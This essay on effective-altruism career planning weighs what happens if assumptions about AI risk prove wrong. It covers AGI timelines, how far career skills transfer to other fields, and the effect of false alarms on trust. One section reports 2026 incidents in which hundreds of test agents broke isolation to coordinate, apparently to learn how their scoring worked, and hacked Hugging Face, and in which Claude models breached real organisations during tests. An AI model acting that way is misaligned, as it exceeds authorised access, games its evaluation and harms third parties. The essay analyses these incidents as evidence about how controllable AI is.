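### AGI comes much later than expected

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039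 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives, very roughly, a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026, the forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, was October 2032. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

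In 2025, the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, moved its forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 it moved them to earlier ones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces similar revisions by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

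| Forecaster | Subject | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Hassabis | AGI | 5 to 10 years away (December 2025) | 2028 or 2029 (October 2026) |
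| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale | 7.86 (summer 2025) | 8.06 (spring 2026) |

The experts' shift is small and concerns AI's impact, not its timing. An 8 on the scale means a technology as important as electricity. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take AI more seriously.

The AI Futures Project's November revision depends heavily on one investigation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Lifland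 and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecasts, and many other people moved their dates after reading it. Forecasters who look independent therefore share an estimate that none of them can fully check. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes because the result matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying, but those statements also came from inside the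 companies.

The best recent evidence for a late arrival is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Naam looked at real work inside AI companies and found that, at 80% success, AI managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

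A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so at the AI Futures Project's estimate of about one doubling every four months, the real-world horizon would reach today's benchmark figure in less than two years. More importantly, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and AGI could be a long way off. But this finding covers only a few months, and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

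Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most, including many of his own, underestimated AI progress rather than overestimating it. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The lack of an effect is consistent with AGI being close, since companies take time to adopt new technology, but also with AI being much better at tests than at jobs.

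If AGI is decades away, much of the technical work done so far will lose its value. A method for detecting deception in the language models of 2026 may not apply to whatever system reaches AGI in 2055. Laws, standards and institutions could last longer, as could basic research on what makes an AI system trustworthy. Most of the people who did this work would still be alive and employable, but they would have passed up other work to meet a deadline that wasn't real.

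The community might also take a long time to notice that its assumptions were wrong. On Alexander's figures, if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2034, there is still an even chance that it will arrive by 2045, so someone who shares his view could always find a reason to stay a few more years. 80,000 Hours stopped referring to "AGI by 2030" after January 2026, and the warning signs it plans to identify will help little with this problem unless they include a date fixed in advance.

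William MacAskill suggests a better test in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. AI companies have been increasing their spending extraordinarily fast and can't do so forever. If that growth reaches its limit before anyone builds better-than-human AI, the chance of building it in any later year falls considerably. MacAskill plans to focus on AI for the next five years and then reassess.

### AGI comes too soon for long training

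A student who starts a four-year doctorate in late 2026 will finish in 2030. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will have surpassed the best human AI researchers about three years before that, and the most important decisions may already have been made.

Suppose she can either do 1 unit of useful work a year starting now, or train for four years and then do 3 units a year. If her work stops mattering after T years, she does T units without training and 3(T − 4) with it, so training is better only if T is more than 6, which means that AGI arrives after 2032. On Alexander's figures it probably will, but on the AI Futures Project's figures she should take a job now, even a modest one. The calculation assumes that a year of work is equally valuable whenever AGI comes. If help is scarcer in worlds where AGI comes soon, she has more reason to start now.

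If AI advances sooner than the community expected, the error would hurt people in training, organisations that recruit students, and research that needs a decade. It would do much less harm to someone who already has a job in the field. MacAskill similarly argues that short timelines favour making better use of the people and money the movement already has, because recruitment and fundraising usually take years to produce results. He also expects that once AI can fill a role, organisations will be able to buy as much AI labour as they can afford. The skills a student spent four years learning might then be worth little to employers.

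People would learn within about a year whether a forecast for 2027 was right, but by then they couldn't get the years of training back. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has said that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. thezvi reports this in *Quickly, There's No Time* and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, but also if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. This advice is hard for one person to follow, because she either starts the doctorate or doesn't, but a community can send some people straight into jobs and let others train.

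Researchers in one branch of the field say they have already run short of time. From the early 2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on theory. Its researchers studied how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved, and how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. They hoped this work would eventually let people build advanced AI on principles they understood. In 2017 MIRI added a new research programme and kept most of it private.

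In December 2020, MIRI reported that it had made limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about, and that they were looking for more promising paths. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become more doubtful that technical work would succeed in time unless policy gave the field longer.

MIRI had become more worried about the danger, and gave up only the belief that its own kind of research could deal with it in time. A donor who supported MIRI in 2014 for its mathematics would have seen that bet largely fail, although some of the mathematics was good and the staff could use their understanding of the problem in their new work. MIRI took roughly ten years to change course, even though its leaders were unusually willing to say that things were going badly.

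### Ordinary engineering turns out to be enough

AI might become extremely capable and still be fairly easy to control. Engineers would find faults, fix them and add safeguards, much as they did with aircraft, and companies would do most of this because customers don't buy products that disobey them. The field would then have overestimated the danger. Some of its methods would end up in ordinary products, but specialists in preventing an AI takeover would have spent their careers guarding against something that was never going to happen.

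The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the view that AI is already easy to control. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking problems. An August investigation listed in METR's *Featured Research* found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

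Anthropic disclosed later that month that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

These agents pursued a goal by means their developers hadn't allowed, and hundreds of them did it together. AI safety researchers had warned about this kind of behaviour, though these agents weren't trying to take over the world. A believer in ordinary engineering can reply that early aircraft often crashed too. The companies found out what had happened and changed their methods. OpenAI announced an ordinary engineering precaution in October when it said it would no longer train its most advanced models on the live internet because of "significant risks", according to reports collected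 in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

So the incidents are evidence for the danger, but not overwhelming evidence. For example, if such incidents had an 80% chance of happening by now in a world where AI is hard to control, and a 50% chance in one where engineers will eventually manage it, someone who started at even odds should move to about 62% for the claim that control is hard. These percentages are illustrative, but a very low second figure would be hard to defend, since new technologies usually go wrong at first. Someone who had thought that present methods already worked would need to shift much more.

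The evidence on severity is more reassuring, at least for last summer's models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. METR also thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The risk may therefore have been low only because the systems weren't yet capable enough, in which case it is little evidence of how well the same methods would control their successors.

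The incidents provide little evidence about the other assumptions. They show that agents are capable hackers, which is slight evidence against a very late AGI but doesn't help settle whether AGI will come in 2027 or 2040. They also don't show that outsiders can fix the problem, or that loss of control matters more than people misusing power. A community would be mistaken to grow more confident in its whole strategy because of the Hugging Face attack, since only one of its assumptions had much to do with the attack.

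If AI systems are easy to control, that will take a long time to become clear. A system may behave well for years because it is reliable, or because it hasn't yet had a good opportunity to misbehave. Researchers will be able to rule out some dangers by testing models in sealed environments, but sceptics and believers may still disagree about whether the next, more capable model will behave the same way.

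### Outsiders can do little, or others would have done it anyway

Even if the danger is real, work on it could add almost nothing, for either of two opposite reasons. Companies and governments may ignore outsiders, in which case independent researchers, campaigners and policy analysts waste their time, though staff inside the companies may still be useful. Or companies and governments may take safety seriously for their own reasons, in which case effective altruists are most replaceable in the company jobs.

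In the example of 1,000 people, the value of an AI career depends heavily on replaceability. The career is worth 10 units if the premise is true, but if somebody else would have done a fraction s of the same good, it adds only 10(1 − s). That is less than the 3 units from other work when s is above 0.7, even if the premise is certain to be true. If the premise has even odds of being true, the threshold for s falls to 0.4. So a person who agrees with her colleagues about how dangerous AI is can still conclude that she should leave, because her employer would have hired somebody nearly as good.

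MacAskill thinks some employers now offer very strong ordinary incentives to do technical safety research, since the jobs are well paid, interesting and high in status. Public campaigning pays much less and attracts much more hostility, so fewer people will do it for selfish reasons. But he also reports an argument that people with an effective altruist outlook are unusually valuable within AI safety because they look for important problems that almost nobody is working on. His examples are information security and the control of untrustworthy AI. If the argument is right, s may be high for a typical researcher but low for a researcher who notices the next neglected problem.

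METR's dealings with Anthropic are the best test so far of whether outsiders can have any effect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Anthropic shared far more of its evidence for a later investigation: unreleased models' test scores, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews.

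But Anthropic still decided what the public could read. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is fair, but it applies to nearly everything an outsider would most want to know. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

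Companies also do some of this work without much outside pressure. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. This could mean that companies would have acted anyway, or that years of argument by outside researchers had persuaded the people who run them. We can't know which, because we can't see how the last decade would have gone without those researchers.

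That makes this the hardest error to detect. Some narrower tests are possible, and one may come soon, since McCandlish says that Anthropic will shortly publish its own view of where it stands against its safety policy. If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed a threshold after METR said so, and then slows down or adds protections, METR's work probably mattered. If Anthropic changes nothing, the case for working outside the companies gets weaker.

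### The danger is real but of another kind

AI could be dangerous mainly because of the people who control it. A company or government with AI that obeys every order might be able to stage a coup without the soldiers, officials and workers who can now refuse to take part. Or people might gradually lose influence as AI does more of the work and makes more of the decisions, even if no AI system rebels.

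MacAskill argues that the AI-related problems outside technical alignment and biosecurity are together at least as important as those two. His list includes AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment, AI's effects on public debate and the welfare of AI systems themselves. He suggests that for now about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on causes outside the movement's classic ones, rising to 30% or more. But few organisations exist to employ them, and there are almost no training routes like those in AI safety. He expects most people to pursue other careers first and switch when these fields are ready.

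Technical work on control would lose the most value from this error, and some of it could even become harmful. A method that makes AI follow its operator's instructions protects against a disobedient AI, but it also helps an operator who wants to seize power. Other work would keep much of its value. Good security stops both foreign spies and rogue generals from stealing a model, and an auditor who knows how to search a model for hidden goals could also search for secret loyalties to its maker. Policy specialists would have to work on different laws, but they could use the same contacts and much of the same knowledge.

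The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI capabilities will stay with a few companies or spread. METR's investigation covered several internal models that Anthropic hadn't released, and thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that companies keep more powerful models than the public can use and run them with far more computing power. This gap could give a few people a large advantage over everybody else. On the other hand, the Chinese company Moonshot promised to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it announced in October that scored higher on one index than every public rival except Claude Opus 5.5. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. If capabilities spread this easily, one group is less likely to monopolise them, but many more people will be able to misuse them.

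People who had prepared for a rebellious AI would discover their mistake within a day if there were a coup, but gradual disempowerment might never produce an event that anyone could point to. They could spend years reassuring everyone that the systems were behaving as intended.

### Telling prevention from a false alarm

Suppose it is 2045, AI is everywhere and nothing terrible has happened. AI safety researchers say their work prevented a catastrophe, while critics say there was never going to be one. Both explanations fit what happened, and people still have the same argument about the Y2K computer bug.

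The more effective people think their work on AI risk was, the less they can learn from the absence of a catastrophe. Someone might begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If she thinks the field had a 90% chance of preventing a real catastrophe, the absence of one should lower her probability only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.5), or 47%. If she thinks the field had a 20% chance of preventing it, her probability should fall to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. A community that was wrong about the danger and also overrated its own effectiveness could therefore go on for decades without noticing either mistake.

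If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to say that the researchers who warned about extinction were right. If it doesn't, they will look wrong, and their reputations can suffer, even if their work prevented it.

Better evidence has to come from something other than the final outcome. Researchers can run a model in a sealed environment with its safeguards off and see whether it attempts something catastrophic. They can compare companies that adopted a precaution with companies that didn't, and investigate near misses such as the Hugging Face attack closely enough to learn what stopped them from getting worse. They can also predict in writing, before a new model exists, what it will do if AI is as hard to control as they believe. If several generations of much more capable models then do none of those things when tested without safeguards, the researchers' work will no longer be a good explanation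 for the absence of a catastrophe.

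## Whether AI safety skills would be useful elsewhere

Someone who learns that she chose the wrong problem can't get back the years she spent on it, but the rest of her career can still be useful if her skills apply in another field. In the example of 1,000 people, a community that worked only on AI, and whose premise turned out to be false, achieved nothing unless its members could do useful work elsewhere.

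An interpretability researcher, who studies what goes on inside AI models, might move to a trading firm and earn more while doing no direct good, or to a malaria charity, where she would take a pay cut and start as a beginner. The community's losses depend on the second kind of move, but most research on changing occupations is about pay. The trading job could also help fight malaria if she donates, since $100,000 a year could pay somebody else to work on it.

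### What each part of a career is worth elsewhere

80,000 Hours' *Career capital* divides career capital into skills, connections, credentials, character and runway, which is how long someone could live comfortably without an income. Nobody seems to have measured how well each part carries over when someone leaves AI safety, so the table below gives rough judgements.

| What she has | Value in a well-paid job | Value in another altruistic cause |
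|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering | High while companies are hiring | Moderate, since most charities need few engineers |
| Interpretability research | High, but mostly at AI companies | Low, apart from general research skills |
| Evaluation (testing what AI systems can and will do) | High | Moderate, and rising as charities use more AI |
| AI policy | Moderate | High in biosecurity, lower in global health |
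| Operations and management | High | High |
| Contacts | Moderate | Low, unless she met people from other causes |
| Reputation and references | High with technical employers | Moderate |
| Savings | Can pay for retraining | Can pay for retraining or a lower salary |

Management probably transfers best. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* points out that practically every organisation needs managers, so managers can work elsewhere even if their whole industry disappears. A finance manager at an AI safety institute could do much the same job at an animal charity.

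Programming is harder to judge. Ten years ago 80,000 Hours told many people to learn to code, and most who followed the advice did well. It now considers that advice much more doubtful, because AI can do short coding tasks better than most human experts. The value of engineering skills also depends on which assumption about AI was wrong. If AI became powerful but was easy to control, companies would still want people who understood it, at least until AI could do their jobs too. If progress stalled for decades, demand for engineers could fall just when safety researchers were looking for work.

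Evaluation skills may transfer to other work better than interpretability skills. 80,000 Hours expects AI to make several skills more valuable, including understanding the weaknesses of different models and designing ways to catch AI workers' errors. Evaluators already do much of this, and a hospital or tax office could use these skills just as a safety institute could.

A technical researcher's most transferable skill may be one she had before she joined the field. Mathematicians can move into economics, physics, biology or machine learning, while people in those fields find it much harder to move into maths. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?* describes how Bilal Chughtai left a cosmology doctorate after a week, took a job that improved his programming, and eventually joined Google DeepMind to work on interpretability. If he ever needed to leave AI, his maths degree might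 help him more than his knowledge of language models.

People enter AI policy and biosecurity policy by many of the same routes. Elena, a student who wanted to work on either AI or pandemics, was working on pandemic prevention at the White House by 21. Rashida Polk, a nurse for eight years, joined a technology policy fellowship and within two years was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19. A policy specialist who knows how a committee works could probably move from AI to biosecurity. Being able to move protects her less if her biosecurity work is also about AI. For example, the new biosecurity track at MATS is for researchers who study where advanced AI and catastrophic biological risk meet, and some of that work would lose its purpose if AI progress stalled.

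Her contacts may be least useful if the premise fails, because the colleagues she would ask for a job would be looking for jobs themselves. This could matter a lot, judging by MATS's 2025 survey of how the programme had helped its alumni. Greater skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV got 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. A reference from a well-known alignment researcher helps a lot with an application to an AI safety institute, but much less with one to a charity that distributes malaria nets.

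General skills aren't necessarily the right choice for everyone. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, Todd distinguishes specialist career capital, useful in a narrow range of jobs, from transferable career capital, useful in many. He thought transferable capital would appeal most to people who believed the coming decades were dangerous but didn't know where the danger would come from. Someone confident that it will come from AI has less reason to want transferable capital, and a community that plans its members' careers as a portfolio also needs specialists.

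### Where people have gone

There don't seem to be any published figures on people who have left AI safety for other causes, or on where former staff of safety organisations work now. The closest figures are from MATS, which reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have co-founded active start-ups in AI safety or security, but doesn't say what happened to the 20% who don't work in the field. Some may have moved to global health, and others may be building AI products or looking for work.

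The alumni survey doesn't show whether AI safety skills would be useful elsewhere. Its employer categories are AI safety, leading AI companies, government and academia, so it wouldn't identify someone who had moved to an animal charity. Only 123 people answered, and those who had stayed in touch and done well were probably more likely to respond. Few people need to leave a field that is growing this fast, so the high share who stay is evidence that AI safety has had jobs for them, but it is weak evidence of how they would manage if those jobs disappeared.

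The evidence is better on how workers' earnings change when their occupation shrinks. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013, comparing those whose occupation later went into steep decline with people of similar age, education, income and location whose occupation didn't. On average, the first group earned only 2 to 5% less than the second over the whole period. Many changed occupation, and some spent time unemployed or retraining.

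The lowest-paid third within each occupation lost more, 8 to 11%. A simple economic model predicts the opposite, that the best typists lose the most when typing jobs disappear, because they are unlikely to be the best cashiers too, while the worst typists have little to lose. The Swedish results make sense if weaker workers also find it harder to get into a new occupation. In AI safety, a collapse would then hurt people who had just entered the field the most and well-known researchers the least.

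The average loss would probably be larger in AI safety than in Sweden. The Swedish occupations mostly shrank slowly, so employers could often wait for people to retire and hire fewer replacements. Sweden also spends heavily on retraining, although Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in noisier American data. If the main donors stopped believing in AI risk, dozens of organisations might close within a year or two. That would be more like a mass layoff, which generally costs workers more than a gradual decline.

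Even a perfect estimate of lost earnings wouldn't show how much less good someone does after changing jobs. The Swedish measure is based on earnings, so it counts no loss for a typist who became a cashier on the same pay, and it would count a safety researcher's move into trading as very successful.

### The 1,000 people in a second period

Suppose the example has a second period, L times as long as the first, and everyone learns at the start of it whether the premise is true. People who then leave AI work at a fraction t of full productivity, and people who enter it work at a fraction u.

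An AI specialist expects 5 units in the first period. In the second, she has an even chance of staying in AI and doing 10L units, and an even chance of leaving and doing 3tL. Her expected total is

5 + L(5 + 1.5t)

Someone who starts in other work does 3 units in the first period. In the second, she either moves into AI and does 10uL or stays where she is and does 3L, so her expected total is

3 + L(5u + 1.5)

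If the periods are equally long and everyone who moves is half as productive, these totals are 10.75 and 7. For the whole community, the figures are:

| Where the 1,000 people start | Premise true | Premise false | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on AI | 20,000 | 1,500 | 10,750 |
| 600 on AI, 400 on other work | 15,200 | 3,300 | 9,250 |
| All on other work | 8,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |

If everyone in a community works on AI risk and that bet turns out to be wrong, being able to change fields reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, because the first period's work is lost and everyone starts the new work at half productivity.

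The AI specialist's lead over the other specialist is

2 + L(3.5 + 1.5t − 5u)

A change in how productive outsiders are when they join AI work later (u) affects the choice more than three times as much as the same change in how useful AI skills are elsewhere (t). This is because an hour of AI work is worth more when the premise is true than an hour of other work is when it is false. If AI skills are useless elsewhere (t = 0) and outsiders can join at full productivity (u = 1), starting in other work is better once L exceeds about 1.33. If outsiders lose more than 30% of their productivity when they join, starting in AI is better however long the second period lasts.

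80,000 Hours' advice suggests that u could be high. Todd told the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 that people with no background in AI can get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months. Daniel Ziegler, who could already program, studied deep reinforcement learning intensively for six weeks and got a job on OpenAI's safety team. Advisers tell these stories to encourage people to join now, but the stories also give people a reason to wait, because someone who can switch in two months loses little by staying in another field until the evidence is clearer. However, the stories come from people who succeeded. MATS has about 18 applicants for each place, so a fair average for u would have to include everyone who tried to enter the field and couldn't.

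The model also assumes that the community finds out the truth, which may never happen. Suppose that t = 0 and u = 1, that the community has only an even chance of finding out, and that the other specialist moves into AI anyway if it doesn't. L then has to exceed 2.67, twice the previous threshold, for her to come out ahead.

Short timelines also change the result. Suppose that AGI arrives at the end of the first period if the premise is true, and that AI safety work no longer matters after that. The second period counts only if the premise is false, so the totals become 5 + 1.5tL for the AI specialist and 3 + 1.5L for the other. If the first period lasts ten years and the specialist has thirty years of work left after it, L is 3, and t must be above about 0.56 for her total to be higher. A young person who expects AGI soon therefore has a strong reason to ask what she would do if AGI didn't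 arrive.

She could probably reach a t of 0.56. If she spent two years retraining and then worked at full productivity for 28, her t over the thirty years would be 0.93. But she would be competing with people who had ten years' experience in the new field, so she might need much longer than two years to reach full productivity.

### Training first or starting now

In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued that most effective altruists should spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital, and that many should do it outside the movement's own organisations. He assumed that influence often comes from networks and credentials as well as skills, that the most important skills transfer fairly well between jobs, and that people do much less good in their first few years than later. He guessed that a new graduate takes six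 months to two years to do more good than she costs her employer. He thought outside experience might plausibly make her more than ten times as valuable as she would have been as a new graduate, though he was very uncertain.

Ngo also saw outside careers as a hedge. If everyone who might have gone into politics had changed careers, nobody would be ready when an unusually good opportunity for a campaign came up in some country. He expected jobs in the movement to grow fast enough that people could return later. AI safety jobs have grown that fast, and the field's shortage of experienced supervisors is roughly what one would expect from his argument.

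Jess Whittlestone took something like the route he recommended. She studied philosophy, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, and later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

In the model's terms, Ngo argues that u can be greater than 1, because outside experience makes someone better at AI work than a person who has only done AI work. If u is 1.2 and t is 0.5, starting elsewhere is better once L exceeds about 1.14. But his tenfold figure doesn't show that u is greater than 1, because it compares an experienced person with a new graduate, not with someone who spent the same years inside the field and would have improved too. Todd says that people who moved into AI around 2016 are now often very senior in the main nonprofits, safety teams and governments, and that he almost wishes he had done the same.

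The main objection to waiting is that people could miss the years when one more person matters most. Todd describes the view that people should act as if AGI is coming soon, because the world would then be least prepared, and if it comes later they can find something else to do. But he says someone with ten years' experience in government may be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He would compromise by planning for a date somewhat later than the earliest plausible one. He thinks students should lean towards the later dates, while people who are already established can concentrate on the early ones.

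The benefit of waiting also depends on the type of work. Researchers in pure maths tend to peak at around 30, and historians at around 50. Americans are more than four times as likely to be in Congress in their sixties as in their thirties. A mathematician who works on alignment theory therefore has less to gain from a decade of preparation than someone who hopes to write AI laws.

80,000 Hours has become warier of long training. In February 2024, it said in *Our new series on building skills* that timelines shouldn't much affect whether to do a doctorate in machine learning. In *How not to lose your job to AI*, it advises people to avoid long training periods and save more money. Most American doctoral students take more than seven years to finish, so one who started in 2026 would probably still be a student in 2033.

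Short training can be worthwhile even on short timelines. If someone has five years left to be useful and spends the first learning to be 30% more productive, she does 5.2 years' worth of work in the remaining four, slightly more than the 5 she would have done without training.

Skipping training is a smaller mistake if she can correct it. In the earlier example, she could produce 1 unit a year now or 3 units a year after four years of training. If AGI is 30 years away, training first yields 78 units. Starting work immediately and never training yields only 30, but she could work for five years, see that AGI isn't close, and train then. That yields 68 units, or 13% less than training first. If AGI instead arrives after four years, the person who trained first will have produced nothing. This favours starting early, if she really would go back to study in her late twenties.

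But leaving university early also lowers t, so the people most confident about AI would be the worst placed if they were wrong. *Career capital* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the final year of college raises earnings by roughly 30%, while each of the first three adds about 6%. A student who drops out before her final year to work on AI safety gives up most of the financial benefit of her degree to save one year. Unless she expects AGI within a few years or has an offer she can't defer, she should probably finish.

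## Whether failed warnings would damage other causes

If the warnings about AI prove wrong, the people who gave them may find it harder to get a hearing about anything else. An effective altruist who runs a malaria charity could lose donors because of forecasts she never made. Four things have to happen first:

1. People connect the warnings about AI with effective altruism by name.
2. The predicted harm doesn't arrive when they expected it, and they notice.
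3. They trust the movement less as a result.
4. They extend that distrust to its work on poverty, animals or pandemics.

The first has clearly happened in the press and in Washington. The second can't yet have happened for the best-known warning, because its deadline is still years away. Research on false alarms gives mixed results on the third. The fourth is the least certain, and it matters most to anyone who wants to hedge.

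In the example of 1,000 people, the 600/400 split guarantees 1,200 units only if the 400 people outside AI achieve as much as usual when the premise fails. If distrust cuts what they achieve by a quarter, the minimum falls to 900 units and the expected total falls from 4,200 to 4,050. Work done under the same name as the AI work therefore loses some of its value as a hedge just when the community needs it. If everyone worked on AI, the community would have no other work to damage, but its members would find it harder to move into other causes, and charities associated with those members could suffer too.

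### What false alarms do to trust

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more, other things being equal. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. But they counted casualties and didn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

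For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or other precautions. But they didn't think they had more false alarms than people elsewhere, so conscious distrust may not explain the difference.

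A larger project found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county didn't predict whether they had taken precautions. Respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false alarms, but the actual average in their counties was about 87%. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also notice when nothing happens. When asked how false alarms affected them, 44% said they became more critical of later warnings, but 58% said they became more likely to listen and follow directions. The answers were self-reported, and nearly all the counties had very high false-alarm ratios, which makes an effect harder to detect.

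*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to testing the third step. In a regional survey, people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted the agency less were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. People's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the system's actual record. Missed tornadoes counted as errors too, so an agency can't protect its reputation simply by warning less.

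Laboratory evidence suggests that false alarms have a modest effect. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the 354 students paid $1,000 to salt and $5,000 if they didn't salt and the roads froze. When the share of false alarms rose from 64% to 68%, students trusted the advice less, followed it less and made worse decisions. Cutting false alarms slightly below the usual level made no significant difference.

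At those prices, salting makes sense whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. A student who salts on nights with a 25% chance is deciding correctly, even though she wastes her money three times out of four. Precautions against an AI catastrophe could likewise be worthwhile even if the most likely result is a false alarm.

According to Mackie's *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (2023), people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, but repeated false alarms are different. A dam siren in Carnation, Washington, has repeatedly gone off by mistake, and one resident told Nautilus that she would now try to find out whether an alarm was real before doing anything.

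These findings apply only loosely to AI. Tornado researchers mostly study how people respond to the next tornado warning, and someone who stops sheltering from tornadoes may still trust the same agency's rain forecasts. People also see many tornado warnings and can learn how often forecasters are right, whereas with AI they may see one famous prediction fail and have little else to judge by.

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers and AI researchers. The studies found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect to be blamed for alarmism and wasted resources if nothing happens. They hesitate more when they would be the only one warning or when the risk is speculative. The studies measure fear of blame, which could be much greater than the blame itself. If it is, people keep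 quiet about some dangers they should mention.

### From one cause to another

Scandals at charities raise a similar problem, because some donors may trust all charities less while others move their money from the disgraced charity to a rival. These effects could offset each other and leave total donations unchanged, so a useful study would have to compare charities that resemble the disgraced one with charities that don't.

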